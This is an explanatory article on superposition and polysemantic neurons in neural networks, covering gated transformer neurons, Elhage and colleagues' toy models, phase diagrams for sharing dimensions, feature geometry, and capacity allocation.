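# Superposition and localised features: when a neural network's computation sits in a few units and when it spreads across many

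## What does it mean for a computation to sit in one unit or to spread across many?

Superposition occurs when a neural network represents more features than it has dimensions to hold them. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents and uses, such as "this text is French". A dimension is one of the numbers in the list, or vector, that a layer produces. Researchers in interpretability try to explain a network's behaviour from its internal parts. They could study the parts one by one if each feature had its own, but if features overlap, they have to separate them first, usually without knowing what the features are.

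Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues were already discussing in 1986 how the representation of one concept can spread over several units, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field. The debate took its current form in 2022, when *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues) showed that small trained networks store features in superposition and remarked that neurons with one clear meaning seemed rare in large language models. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argued nearly the opposite about current models, claiming that most of their neurons have one main job.

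People often confuse whether several features share the same units with whether a given task needs many units. Either can be true without the other.

### The parts of a transformer

A transformer, the design behind current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector, called the residual stream, for each one. Every layer reads from this vector and adds to it, and at the end the model turns it into a score for each possible next token. A channel is one coordinate of the residual stream. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, which works on one token at a time. A neuron is one hidden unit of an MLP, measured after the nonlinearity, the step that makes the MLP's computation nonlinear.

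In older designs that step is often a ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Llama, OLMo and many other recent models use a gated neuron instead, usually of a type called SwiGLU. Gerstner and Schütze (2026), in *GLUScope*, a tool for inspecting such neurons, write out what a single one does. It has three weight vectors: a gate vector g, an input vector u and an output vector w. With x for the residual stream (after a rescaling step), the activation is

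a = Swish(g · x) × (u · x), where Swish(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z)),

and the neuron adds a × w to the residual stream. Swish is close to z when z is large and positive and close to zero when z is very negative. In between it dips slightly below zero, never lower than about −0.28. The other factor, u · x, can take any value of either sign. Suppose g · x is 3, so that the gate is open and Swish gives 2.86. If u · x is 2, the activation is 5.7 and the neuron adds a large multiple of w. If u · x is −2, the activation is −5.7 and the neuron subtracts the same amount.

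So one neuron can push the model's prediction in two opposite directions, and the texts that cause one push may have nothing in common with the texts that cause the other. Some researchers therefore treat positive and negative activations separately and call each a neuron pole. Training determines arbitrarily which pole is positive. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, point out that flipping the signs of both u and w leaves the neuron's effect unchanged. A tool that collects only the strongest positive activations therefore shows just one of the two poles, and which one it shows is arbitrary.

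Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in a Llama model that adds the token "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The gate is open only when the activation is negative, so the neuron adds "John" through the reverse of its output vector. An automated description of when the neuron activates does not mention John.

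Sorting a neuron's activations by sign does not always separate its roles, because the activation is a product of two factors and each sign can arise in two ways. In OLMo-7B, Gerstner and Schütze studied a neuron whose output vector points towards the token "again". On 67.7 per cent of tokens the gate is open and the other factor is negative, so the neuron suppresses "again". Where this effect is strongest, the next token is usually an adverb such as "meanwhile" or "instead". On 17 per cent of tokens both factors are negative, which makes the product positive, and the texts where "again" is a likely next word fall in this group. The product is also positive when both factors are positive, but Gerstner and Schütze found no pattern in those cases.

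### Features, directions and axes

"Feature" is harder to define than "neuron". Elhage and colleagues consider three definitions: any function of the input, any property that humans understand, and any property to which a large enough network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They prefer the last, though they admit it is slightly circular. In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022), Olah objected to the first because it would make "car or cat" as good a feature as "car". The definition matters because superposition means having more features than dimensions, and the number of features depends on what counts as one. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues note in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026) that whether a single neuron has several meanings can similarly depend on what the observer considers one concept.

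Most of this research assumes that each feature has a feature direction, a fixed vector that the network adds in proportion to how strongly the feature is present. With strengths f₁, f₂ and so on, and directions d₁, d₂ and so on, the layer's vector is

h = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

The dot product of h with a feature's direction estimates that feature's value. The estimate is exact when all the directions have length one and are at right angles to each other. If two directions overlap, the estimate for one feature includes part of the other's value, an error called interference.

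Feature directions need not line up with neurons, but they might if the network has a privileged basis, a set of axes that the architecture makes special. An MLP has one because the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately. Olah compares this to computer memory, where programs tend to keep one thing per byte because processors operate on bytes. The residual stream has no such axes in principle, because one could rotate the whole vector, undo the rotation in the weights that read from it, and have a model with identical outputs and quite different channels. A neuron is monosemantic if it responds to one feature and polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated ones.

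The answer may also differ between parts of a model. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like superposition in the residual stream, where the need for compression is greater, but not in the MLP neurons.

Where features do overlap, researchers usually use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that learns to rewrite activations as a few active entries from a large dictionary of directions. They hope that each entry matches one feature. Researchers use either SAE entries or neurons to build circuits, which are sets of units and connections that together produce a behaviour. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared the two in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* and found neurons to be as sparse a basis as SAE entries.

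### One example in four versions

All but the last row of the table use a layer with two gated neurons, A and B, in a network that tracks whether a text is French and whether it contains computer code. The last row uses a much larger layer.

| Version | Neurons | Features | Polysemantic neurons | Superposition | Neurons that a task needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own neurons | 2 | 2 | none | no | 1 to flag French |
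| Rotated by 45 degrees | 2 | 2 | both | no | 2 to flag French |
| Three features in two dimensions | 2 | 3 | both | yes | 1 to flag French, 2 to flag code |
| A thousand neurons | 1,000 | 1,000 | none | no | 1,000 to place every town |

When each feature has its own neuron, French has the direction (1, 0) and code has (0, 1), so neuron A represents French and neuron B represents code. Researchers test this kind of interpretation by ablation. They replace a unit's activation with zero, an average or its value from another input, and see what the model loses. In this example, zeroing neuron A removes the French feature and nothing else.

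Rotating both feature directions by 45 degrees gives French the direction (0.71, 0.71) and code the direction (−0.71, 0.71). French text now raises the activation of both neurons, while code lowers A and raises B, so both neurons are polysemantic. The directions are still at right angles, so a dot product recovers each feature without interference. Zeroing A does much more damage than before, because the readings for French and code become identical. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses rotations like this one to argue for defining superposition by feature directions, without reference to neurons. Its definition requires that the directions overlap and that a single decoder, a rule for reading features back, recovers each feature to a stated accuracy.

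Rotated axes may be useful to a network. Plain ReLU neurons cannot multiply two quantities x and y directly, but they can approximate squares, and xy equals ((x + y)² − (x − y)²) / 4. A network that computes xy this way needs neurons that respond to the sum and the difference, which correspond to the x and y axes rotated by 45 degrees. Whether these neurons count as polysemantic or clean depends on whether the features are taken to be x and y or their sum and difference.

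A two-dimensional layer can represent a third feature, verse, if the directions are spaced 120 degrees apart: French at (1, 0), code at (−0.5, 0.87) and verse at (−0.5, −0.87). Three directions in a plane cannot all be at right angles to each other, so this is superposition. For a French text with no code or verse, the three dot products are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. A ReLU in the next layer sets the two negative values to zero, so the reading is exact. For a French text that contains code, French and code each read 0.5, half their true strength. If all three features are present at full strength, the vectors cancel and the layer's activations are all zero.

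Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often features occur together. If French, code and verse each appear independently in half of all inputs, a French text has a 75 per cent chance of containing code, verse or both. If each appears in 1 per cent of inputs, the chance is about 2 per cent. The trade-off is better in large layers than in this small one, because the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, as Elhage and colleagues explain. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) describes the favourable case as one with far fewer active features than neurons, and far fewer neurons than features.

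Suppose the small layer instead had a thousand neurons, each of which responds to the name of one town and supplies its country. A quiz about all thousand towns is a distributed task, because performance depends on many neurons and zeroing any one of them lowers the score by only a tenth of a per cent. Yet every neuron is still monosemantic, and no two features overlap. Any single question needs only one neuron, so the number of neurons required depends on whether the task is one question or the whole quiz. Distributed computation can be legible in real models too. Shone and Dunlap report that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, and that these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact.

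Features can also be in superposition when each depends on only one neuron. For example, a neuron could represent French on its positive pole and code on its negative pole, which puts two features in one dimension. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) describes the general case, in which a neuron represents several features and no other neuron represents any of them. Shi and colleagues calculate that when two sparse features share one dimension, every linear decoder leaves at least half the variance of each feature unexplained, while a ReLU decoder approaches full recovery as the features become rarer. Counting features per pole, as Cammarata does, would give two clean poles for the French and code neuron even though the neuron as a whole is polysemantic, so clean poles alone do not rule out superposition.

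Polysemantic neurons, superposition and distributed tasks are three separate things, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for another. If a network represents more features than it has neurons, some neurons must be polysemantic. But a polysemantic neuron does not prove that features outnumber neurons, because the features may simply lie along directions that do not match individual neurons. Similarly, a task that survives the loss of any single neuron may rely on overlapping features, on one feature spread over many neurons, or on many neurons with one feature each. Ablation scores for the whole task are not enough to distinguish these cases.

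### Three meanings of "sparse"

The word "sparse" causes similar trouble, because researchers apply it to data, to activations and to weights.

Feature sparsity is how rarely a feature is present in the data. In their toy models, Elhage and colleagues write it as S, the probability that a feature's value is zero, so a feature with S = 0.99 appears on one input in a hundred. Activation sparsity is how few neurons matter on a given input. Tigges and colleagues measured it in a large language model by zeroing the weakest activations, and found that the model lost little when they removed more than nine tenths of those they tested. Activation sparsity can be stated as a share of the neurons or as a number, and the choice affects the conclusion. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) compared 23 open models and found that larger ones need a smaller share of their neurons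 per token but more neurons in total. Weight sparsity is how few of the connections between units are nonzero. Barez and colleagues list feature-sparse and weight-sparse training as separate methods for building networks that are easier to interpret.

None of these guarantees the others. In the three-feature layer above, code may appear in only one input in a million, which is extreme feature sparsity, but both neurons are active whenever it appears. A network can also have few active neurons on every input while all of its weights are nonzero.

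In the toy models, feature sparsity lets the network pack more features into the same dimensions, because rare features are seldom active together and so seldom interfere. This makes it the easiest of the three to misunderstand, since readers may expect a rare feature to get a specialist neuron. Elhage and colleagues trained a model with five features and two dimensions. When the features were always present, the model represented only the two most important, each in its own dimension. When each feature was absent 90 per cent of the time, the model represented all five, in overlapping directions that pointed to the corners of a pentagon.

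## When does a small trained network give a feature its own dimension?

The five features in a pentagon come from experiments that Elhage and colleagues ran on what they call the ReLU output model. They generated the data themselves, so they knew what the features were, how often each occurred and how much each mattered, which nobody knows for a language model. In the simplest cases, one can work out on paper when the network gives a feature its own dimension, makes it share one, or leaves it out.

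### The ReLU output model

Each input is a list x of n numbers, one per feature. A feature's value is zero with probability S and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. The network has to squeeze the list into m numbers, where m is smaller than n, and then reconstruct it:

h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

The matrix W has one column per feature, and column Wᵢ is the direction of feature i in the m-dimensional layer. To read feature i back, the network takes the dot product of h with Wᵢ, adds a bias bᵢ (a constant learned for that feature) and applies the ReLU. Training adjusts W and b to reduce the weighted squared error

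L = Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²,

added up over features and inputs, where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i. Elhage and colleagues think of x as the activations of an imaginary larger network in which every feature has its own neuron. The experiment measures how well a smaller layer can store them.

After training, each feature's column in W has a length near 1 if the network represents the feature and near 0 if it does not. If such a represented feature's column is at right angles to all the others, the feature has its own dimension. That dimension need not line up with a single neuron, because the hidden layer h has no nonlinearity and so no privileged basis. The next section covers models with a nonlinearity in the hidden layer.

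One set of experiments used 20 features and 5 dimensions, with each feature 30 per cent less important than the one before. When every feature was always present, the network gave the five most important features a dimension each and ignored the other fifteen. As the features became rarer, it began to store some of the less important ones in pairs that pointed in opposite directions. The most important features kept their own dimensions for longest, but even they shared dimensions when features were rarest. A larger version with 80 features and 20 dimensions behaved similarly.

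### Why the ReLU makes sharing worthwhile

Without the ReLU on the output, none of this sharing happens. The linear version, x′ = WᵀWx + b, learns the m most important features at every level of sparsity. In effect it performs principal component analysis (PCA), the standard method of summarising data by the few directions that account for most of its variation. Elhage and colleagues explain why with a formula adapted from earlier work on linear networks. For normally distributed inputs, the loss is roughly

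L ≈ Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − |Wᵢ|²)² + Σ Iⱼ(Wⱼ · Wᵢ)²,

where the second sum runs over all pairs of different features. The first sum shrinks as the network represents more features. The second is the cost of interference.

If a linear network has one dimension for two equally important features, representing one and ignoring the other, W = (1, 0), gives a loss of 1. Storing both in opposite directions, W = (1, −1), removes that loss but adds an interference loss of 2. Storing both at reduced length can lower the total to 1 at best, so a linear network never gains by making features share a dimension.

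With the ReLU, the cost depends on how many features are present at once. Elhage and colleagues therefore split the loss by that number:

L = SⁿL₀ + (1 − S)Sⁿ⁻¹L₁ + … + (1 − S)ⁿLₙ,

where Lₖ covers the inputs with exactly k features present. When features are rare, the first two terms dominate. With 20 features that are each present 1 per cent of the time, about 82 per cent of inputs are empty, 17 per cent contain one feature and fewer than 2 per cent contain more. L₀ only penalises positive biases, so most of the trade-off is in L₁. For a feature present at full strength, it is

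L₁ = Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ReLU(|Wᵢ|² + bᵢ))² + Σ Iⱼ ReLU(Wⱼ · Wᵢ + bⱼ)².

This resembles the linear formula, except that interference now adds to the loss only if it is positive after the bias. Negative overlaps add nothing, as in the triangle of French, code and verse. The pair W = (1, −1), which added 2 to the loss in the linear network, adds nothing here as long as only one feature is present.

The bias extends this to small positive overlaps. In a regular pentagon, neighbouring directions have a dot product of 0.31, so each feature slightly raises the readings of its two neighbours. A small negative bias removes these increases. It also lowers the readings of features that are present, and the trained networks compensate with somewhat longer columns.

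### Two features in one dimension

The smallest version of the problem has two features and one dimension. Each feature is present with probability p = 1 − S, independently of the other. The more important feature has importance 1, and the other has importance r, between 0 and 1. The network can drop the less important feature or store both in opposite directions.

If it drops the lesser feature, it reproduces the other one perfectly and can only output a constant for the missing one. The best constant is the average value, p/2. The remaining error is the variance, which is the average square, p/3, minus the square of the average, p²/4. Dropping the feature therefore costs

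r(p/3 − p²/4).

If it stores both in opposite directions, the layer holds x₁ − x₂, and the outputs are ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁). These are exact unless both features are present. Suppose the values are 0.8 and 0.3. The layer then holds 0.5 and the outputs are 0.5 and 0, so both are too low by 0.3. Both errors always equal the smaller of the two values, and the average square of the smaller of two random numbers between 0 and 1 is 1/6. Both features are present with probability p², so sharing costs

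p²(1 + r)/6.

Sharing is therefore better when

p < 4r/(2 + 5r).

For equally important features (r = 1) the threshold is 0.57, so sharing is better even if each feature is present on half of all inputs. The threshold falls to 0.16 for r = 0.1 and to about 0.02 for r = 0.01, because a minor feature has to be rare before representing it is worth the interference with a major one.

In *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) generalise this comparison. Dropping a rare feature adds loss proportional to p, while storing it opposite another independent feature adds loss proportional to p². So when features are equally important and rare enough, giving every stored feature its own dimension is never the best arrangement.

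Elhage and colleagues mapped the same problem by experiment. They fixed the importance of one feature at 1 and varied the importance of an "extra" feature from 0.1 to 10, along with how often both features occurred. For each combination they trained ten networks, discarded the one with the highest loss and averaged the rest. The extra feature had three possible outcomes: the network ignored it, stored it in superposition, or gave it the only dimension and dropped the original feature. The formula above gives these ranges of importance for each outcome:

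| Probability that each feature is present | Extra feature ignored | Shared | Dedicated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | below 1 | never | above 1 |
| 0.5 | below 0.67 | 0.67 to 1.5 | above 1.5 |
| 0.3 | below 0.24 | 0.24 to 4.2 | above 4.2 |
| 0.1 | below 0.06 | 0.06 to 17.5 | above 17.5 |

A feature gets its own dimension if it is much more important than the other feature or if both are common. Rarity alone is never enough, and at p = 0.1 the two features share a dimension at every level of importance the experiment tested.

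Elhage and colleagues call the boundaries phase changes, by analogy with water freezing. A different arrangement has the lower loss on each side, and at the boundary the best weights jump from one to the other. They found such jumps both in the trained networks and when they calculated the losses themselves. With three features and two dimensions, an important extra feature can also have a dimension to itself while the other two features share the remaining one.

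The boundaries are a little less tidy than the table suggests, because training can find weights between these simple options. In a comment published with the web version of the paper by Elhage and colleagues, Tom McGrath of DeepMind exactly solved the case of two features in one dimension, without a bias. He found that the best weights sometimes change smoothly with sparsity, which explains a blurry patch in the experimental map where the three regions meet. He also found a fourth outcome, in which two common and important features point the same way and the network outputs a blend of them. The missing bias helps to explain this outcome. Without a bias, dropping one of two equal features gives a loss of p/3, while outputting their average for both gives a loss of p/3 − p²/4. With a bias, the two options give the same loss.

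The thresholds also depend on the values that features take. For features that are either on or off, Shi and colleagues find that sharing is better below p = 0.5 if the network outputs zero for a dropped feature, and below p = 1/3 if it outputs the feature's average. They also review a related model from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, in which sharing can be optimal only if a feature's kurtosis is above 3, the value for a normal distribution. Kurtosis is the average fourth power of a feature divided by the square of its average square. A feature that is +1 or −1 with equal chance when present, and otherwise zero, has a kurtosis of 1/p, so sharing can be optimal only if the feature is present less than a third of the time. If its nonzero values are spread evenly between −1 and 1, that limit rises to 60% of the time. Redwood's researchers also found that the phase diagram looks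 quite different with other activation functions.

### Fractions of a dimension

With more features and dimensions, "shared" covers many different arrangements. Elhage and colleagues measure how much room each feature gets by its dimensionality:

Dᵢ = |Wᵢ|² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)²,

where Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ rescaled to length one and the sum includes feature i itself. A feature at right angles to all others has D = 1, and an ignored feature counts as 0. In an opposite pair, each feature overlaps fully with itself and with its partner, so D = 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. In a triangle, where the dot products are −0.5, D = 1/(1 + 0.25 + 0.25) = 2/3. Three such features use up exactly the two dimensions available. In general the dimensionalities add up to at most m, as Shi and colleagues note, so room for one feature comes at the expense of others.

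The main experiment used 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions. As the features became rarer, the average number of dimensions per stored feature fell unevenly. It stayed near 1 while features were common, then near 1/2 over a wide range of sparsity in which the network stored features in opposite pairs. The dimensionalities of individual features clustered at a few fractions: 3/4 for features arranged as a tetrahedron, 2/3 for a triangle, 1/2 for a pair, 2/5 for a pentagon and 3/8 for a square antiprism (two squares, one twisted against the other).

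These shapes resemble the solutions to the Thomson problem, which is about how electrons spread out on a sphere. They are similar because, if all stored features have length one and there is no bias, the L₁ formula reduces to the problem of arranging points on a sphere with as little positive overlap as possible.

Large arrangements often consist of small ones at right angles to each other. For example, five features in three dimensions can form a triangle in one plane and an opposite pair along the remaining axis. Each feature in the triangle then has D = 2/3, each feature in the pair has D = 1/2, and the two groups do not interfere with each other. A feature in superposition may therefore overlap with only one or two others, even in a layer that holds hundreds. Interference from several features is also less likely to add up on the same input.

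All of this assumes that the features are equally frequent. Elhage and colleagues also trained networks to represent five features in two dimensions, with four present on 5 per cent of inputs and the fifth at a frequency they varied. The other four moved away from the fifth as it became more common, leaving it more room, and moved closer as it became rarer. Once it was about 2.5 times rarer than the others, those four formed two opposite pairs instead of a pentagon with it, and the network no longer represented the rare feature. Training did not always reach the better of the two arrangements, so the researchers trained each network several times and kept the version with the lowest loss.

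### Features that occur together

So far the features have been independent, but real ones often are not. For example, fur, ears and eyes tend to appear in the same pictures. In the two-feature calculation, sharing causes errors only when both features are present. If that happens with probability q, the loss from sharing is q(1 + r)/6. If the features never occur together, q is zero and sharing causes no loss. If they always occur together, q equals p and the loss is at least rp/3, which is more than the loss from dropping the less important one. Such features should therefore never be stored as an opposite pair, however rare they are.

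Elhage and colleagues trained networks with two dimensions to represent two pairs of features. The networks placed the members of a pair at right angles when they always occurred together, so any overlap was between features from different pairs. Members that never occurred together were placed in opposite directions. With three pairs of co-occurring features, there was no longer room for right angles, and the features formed a hexagon with members of the same pair side by side. Features in a pair then raise each other's readings, which does less harm when both are present anyway.

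The same effect can hide superposition from anyone who looks at only one kind of input. Another experiment used a ten-dimensional layer and 20 features in two groups of ten, with the features in each group always occurring together. The network placed the features within each group almost exactly at right angles to one another, and the overlaps were between the groups. A researcher who tested the network only on inputs from one group would find ten separate features in ten dimensions and no sign of superposition. Elhage and colleagues call each group's arrangement a local almost-orthogonal basis. If real networks have such bases, simple methods such as PCA may work well on a narrow type of text. But they would not be enough to support claims about the model's behaviour in general, which safety arguments depend on.

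If co-occurring features have too few dimensions, the network can merge them. Suppose two equally important features always occur together, with unrelated values, and share one dimension. If the network stores their sum and outputs the average for both, the loss is p/12. At p = 0.1, that is about a quarter of the loss from dropping one of them. The network has in effect replaced the two features with their first principal component and discarded the difference between them.

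Elhage and colleagues observed this with three such pairs in two dimensions. When each pair was present on less than about 5 per cent of inputs, the network kept all six features separate. It merged one pair at 5 to 15 per cent, two pairs at around 15 to 20 per cent, and all three above 25 per cent. Above 50 per cent, the result was essentially PCA. Whether a merged pair counts as two features or one is partly a matter of definition, and a method that looks for two separate directions would not find them.

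A network can sometimes let correlated features overlap instead of keeping them apart or merging them. Shi and colleagues describe more recent work in which overlapping features that tend to occur together helped to reconstruct each other. Those models arranged their features in clusters and rings that resemble structures researchers have reported in language models.

### From partial to full representation

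The experiments above used at most a few hundred features, but Guo and colleagues trained the same kind of network with 10,000, all equally important and, at first, equally frequent, and varied the width m. In narrow networks the features split into two groups, one with columns of ordinary length and one with columns close to zero, although nothing in the data distinguished them. The researchers call this partial representation. As the width grew, the network represented more features, until at a critical width it represented all of them. The change was continuous, unlike the jumps in the two-feature case.

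The critical width depends mainly on E, the average number of features present at once:

m* ≈ E log(n/E), up to a constant factor.

With E = 50 and n = 10,000, this gives about 265, and trained networks of width 350 and above represented every feature. At width 350, that is nearly 29 features per dimension.

The reasoning is the same as for two features. Leaving a feature out adds a fixed amount to the loss, whatever the network's width. Representing it exposes it to interference, which grows with the number of features present and shrinks as the network gets wider. Below the critical width, most of the loss comes from missing features, and extra width reduces the loss only slowly. Well above it, most of the loss comes from interference and falls in proportion to 1/m.

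Extra width did not, however, give features their own dimensions. The networks of Guo and colleagues represented more features than they had dimensions on both sides of the transition, and the number of features per dimension was highest around the critical width. As the networks widened, features that had been missing were first represented in dimensions shared with other features.

The formula for m* also matches a limit from compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering a sparse list from a small number of measurements. Elhage and colleagues used that limit in 2022 to bound how much superposition their model could achieve. If each feature is present with a fixed probability, adding features adds interference, so the number that a layer can recover grows only in proportion to its width, even though the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially.

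*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* proves related results for features that are either on or off. With suitably spread directions and a small negative bias, a layer with d dimensions can identify which of n features are present if about d/log n of them are active at random. If it has to work for every combination of active features, the safe number is only about the square root of d. The larger number therefore depends on the combinations that cause errors being rare.

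Guo and colleagues also changed the statistics of the data. When some features were more frequent than others, the critical width rose, because the rarest features were the last to be worth representing. The loss still fell, because the frequent features took up more room and had less interference. When the strengths of active features varied more, the critical width fell but the loss rose. Their theory suggests that a larger spread in the number of features per input should also raise the critical width. The theory only covers correlations in which all features are interchangeable, so it does not apply to groups like fur, ears and eyes.

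### Which results should carry over to real networks?

The basic findings are well supported for the toy model, and researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind, OpenAI and elsewhere independently reproduced many of them. It is less clear how well they apply to real networks, and Elhage and colleagues were more confident about some results than others. They expected real networks to show superposition, as well as the mixture of monosemantic and polysemantic neurons they found in models with hidden neurons.

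"Toy Models of Superposition" tentatively links superposition to adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes designed to cause errors. When features overlap, slight changes to many unimportant features can add up to a large error in an important one. In the toy model, vulnerability to such changes more than tripled as superposition formed. But adversarial examples also have good explanations that do not involve superposition.

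They were least sure about the geometry, which seemed to them "too elegant to be true", and about the course of training, during which features jumped from one fraction of a dimension to another. Later work gives some reason for this caution. Guo and colleagues predicted the behaviour of their much larger networks fairly well by treating the overlaps as random noise, without considering triangles or pentagons. Shi and colleagues note that Redwood's version of the model forms one large block of overlapping features, while the ReLU model forms small shapes.

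To apply the phase diagram to a language model, we would need to know how frequent and how important its features are. Elhage and colleagues listed estimating both as an open problem, but they thought many features must be very rare. For example, language models can give facts about people with only a modest public presence, each of whom probably comes up in fewer than one in a million tokens. If such features are also fairly independent, the toy model implies that they share dimensions or go unrepresented. But the toy network only has to copy its input, whereas an MLP layer has to compute something new from its features, which may require more width than storing them.

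## Why do some toy neurons hold one feature and others several?

We can use the networks in the previous section to show that features share dimensions, but not that they share neurons, because the hidden layer has no privileged basis. Adding a nonlinearity to each hidden unit, as in an MLP, creates one, because most rotations of the layer then change what the network computes.

### How a nonlinearity ties features to neurons

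In the layer that represents French and code, a ReLU changes nothing if each feature has its own neuron, because neither activation is ever negative. If the feature directions are rotated by 45 degrees, a text that contains only code produces (−0.71, 0.71), which the ReLU turns into (0, 0.71). The dot products with the French and code directions are then both 0.5, so the text reads as half French. The ReLU causes this interference, since the same rotation is harmless in a linear layer.

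*The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) trained small networks on images of handwritten digits, applying the nonlinearity along directions other than the neuron axes. Before training, the representations had no consistent alignment. After training, they lined up with the new directions and not with the neurons. So neurons are special only because designers usually apply the nonlinearity along their axes.

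### A hidden layer with nothing to compute

Elhage and colleagues added a ReLU to the hidden layer of their earlier model:

h = ReLU(Wx), x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

The toy networks had ten input features and five neurons, with each feature 25 per cent less important than the one before. Such small networks were hard to optimise, so the researchers trained 1,000 for each level of sparsity and kept the one with the lowest loss. Each row of the weight matrix W shows which features one neuron responds to, so a monosemantic neuron's row has a single nonzero weight.

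When features were common, the neurons were monosemantic, meaning each represented one feature. As features became rarer, some neurons began to represent a few features each, then more as rarity increased. At intermediate levels of rarity, the same network contained some neurons with one feature and others with several. Marius Hobbhahn, then a PhD student at the University of Tübingen, repeated these experiments and got the same results.

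The opposite pairs of the previous section no longer work here, because the hidden ReLU deletes whichever feature points in the negative direction. Instead, features typically corresponded to sets of neurons, which can make room for more features than neurons. For example, five neurons form ten different pairs, so each of the ten features could have its own pair. If every weight within a pair is 1 and every output bias is −1, a feature at full strength activates both its neurons and its output is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. The output for any feature that shares one of those neurons is 1 − 1 = 0, and the rest get −1, which the output ReLU sets to zero. Each neuron then helps represent four features. However, weak features disappear (one at half strength has an output of 0), and features present together can produce incorrect outputs.

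Elhage and colleagues point out a serious weakness in the model. Its task is to copy the input, and a hidden ReLU doesn't help with that. If the hidden layer has biases, training makes them all positive, so the neurons stay above zero and behave linearly. In the rotated example, adding 1 to both neurons turns (−0.71, 0.71) into (0.29, 1.71), which the ReLU leaves unchanged. Without biases but with enough features, the network imitates a bias by averaging over many of them. The neurons therefore matter only when the network cannot avoid the nonlinearity.

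### Neurons that compute absolute values

For a task that needs the nonlinearity, Elhage and colleagues trained networks to output the absolute value of each feature. A feature is still usually zero, but otherwise lies anywhere between −1 and 1. The input and output weights are now separate:

h = ReLU(W₁x), y = ReLU(W₂h + b).

Two ReLU neurons can compute an absolute value exactly, since

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

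For x = −0.6, the first neuron outputs 0 and the second outputs 0.6. With three features and six neurons, the trained network used this method, with one neuron for each feature's positive values and one for its negative values.

The main experiment had 100 features and only 40 neurons, enough to handle 20 features this way. Each feature was 20 per cent less important than the one before. When features were common, each neuron represented a single feature. When they were rare enough, the network handled more features than it had neurons. At intermediate frequencies, many neurons were pure and a few were highly polysemantic, and the neurons for the most important features tended to be pure. This matches the phase diagram for dimensions, in which important features are the last to share a dimension as features become rarer.

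Many neurons also had one primary feature with a large weight and one or more secondary features with small weights. Suppose the weights are 1 and 0.2. If only one feature is present, any activation above 0.2 must come from the primary feature, while an activation of 0.1 could come from either the primary or a secondary feature. Someone who looked only at the strongest activations would think the neuron was monosemantic. Elhage and colleagues saw a resemblance to language models, where researchers had found neurons that seem to respond to one feature at their strongest activations and to several at weaker ones. A later section covers the dispute over how much those weak activations matter in real neurons.

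The experiment does not measure how much the network gains when features share neurons. Changing the sparsity changes the task, so losses at different sparsity levels are not comparable.

### The asymmetric motif

In one of these networks, Elhage and colleagues worked out how the shared neurons avoid ruining each other's outputs. For a neuron that handles the positive side of feature a and the negative side of feature b, the trained network used unequal input weights, such as [2, −1/2], and output weights with the reciprocal magnitudes, [1/2, 2], instead of the obvious [1, −1] and [1, 1].

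| Weights | Input | Activation | Output for a | Output for b | Correct outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | a = 1, b = 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 and 0 |
| Equal | a = 0, b = −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 and 1 |
| Unequal | a = 1, b = 0 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 1 and 0 |
| Unequal | a = 0, b = −1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 | 0 and 1 |

With equal weights, the two inputs give identical outputs. With unequal weights, b adds only 0.25 to the output for a, but a adds 4 to the output for b, four times as much as before. A second neuron corrects this larger error by inhibiting the output for b whenever a is positive. If that neuron's activation is ReLU(a) and its output weight on b is −5, the total for b falls from 4 to −1, and the output ReLU sets it to zero. When only b is present, the second neuron is inactive and the output for b is still 1. The only remaining error on single-feature inputs is the 0.25 that b adds to the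 output for a.

If both features are present, with a = 1 and b = −1, the first neuron contributes 5 to b and the second removes all of it, so b is lost. As in the previous section, sharing works well only if the features rarely occur together. The motif is also worthwhile only if the second neuron does something besides inhibit, since otherwise two neurons could handle the two jobs separately.

### Capacity as a budget

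*Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues, 2022), the paper behind the Redwood Research model mentioned earlier, treats the question of why the most important features get the pure neurons as one of dividing limited capacity among features. A feature's capacity is its dimensionality, the fraction of a dimension it occupies.

When the loss is at its minimum, moving a little capacity from one partly represented feature to another can't reduce it, so a little extra capacity must reduce the loss by the same amount for each of them. A feature gets a full dimension if the last increment of capacity still reduces the loss by more than that amount, and none if even the first increment reduces it by less. Sharing also requires diminishing returns. If each increment reduced the loss by more than the one before, the best division would give every feature either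 a full dimension or none.

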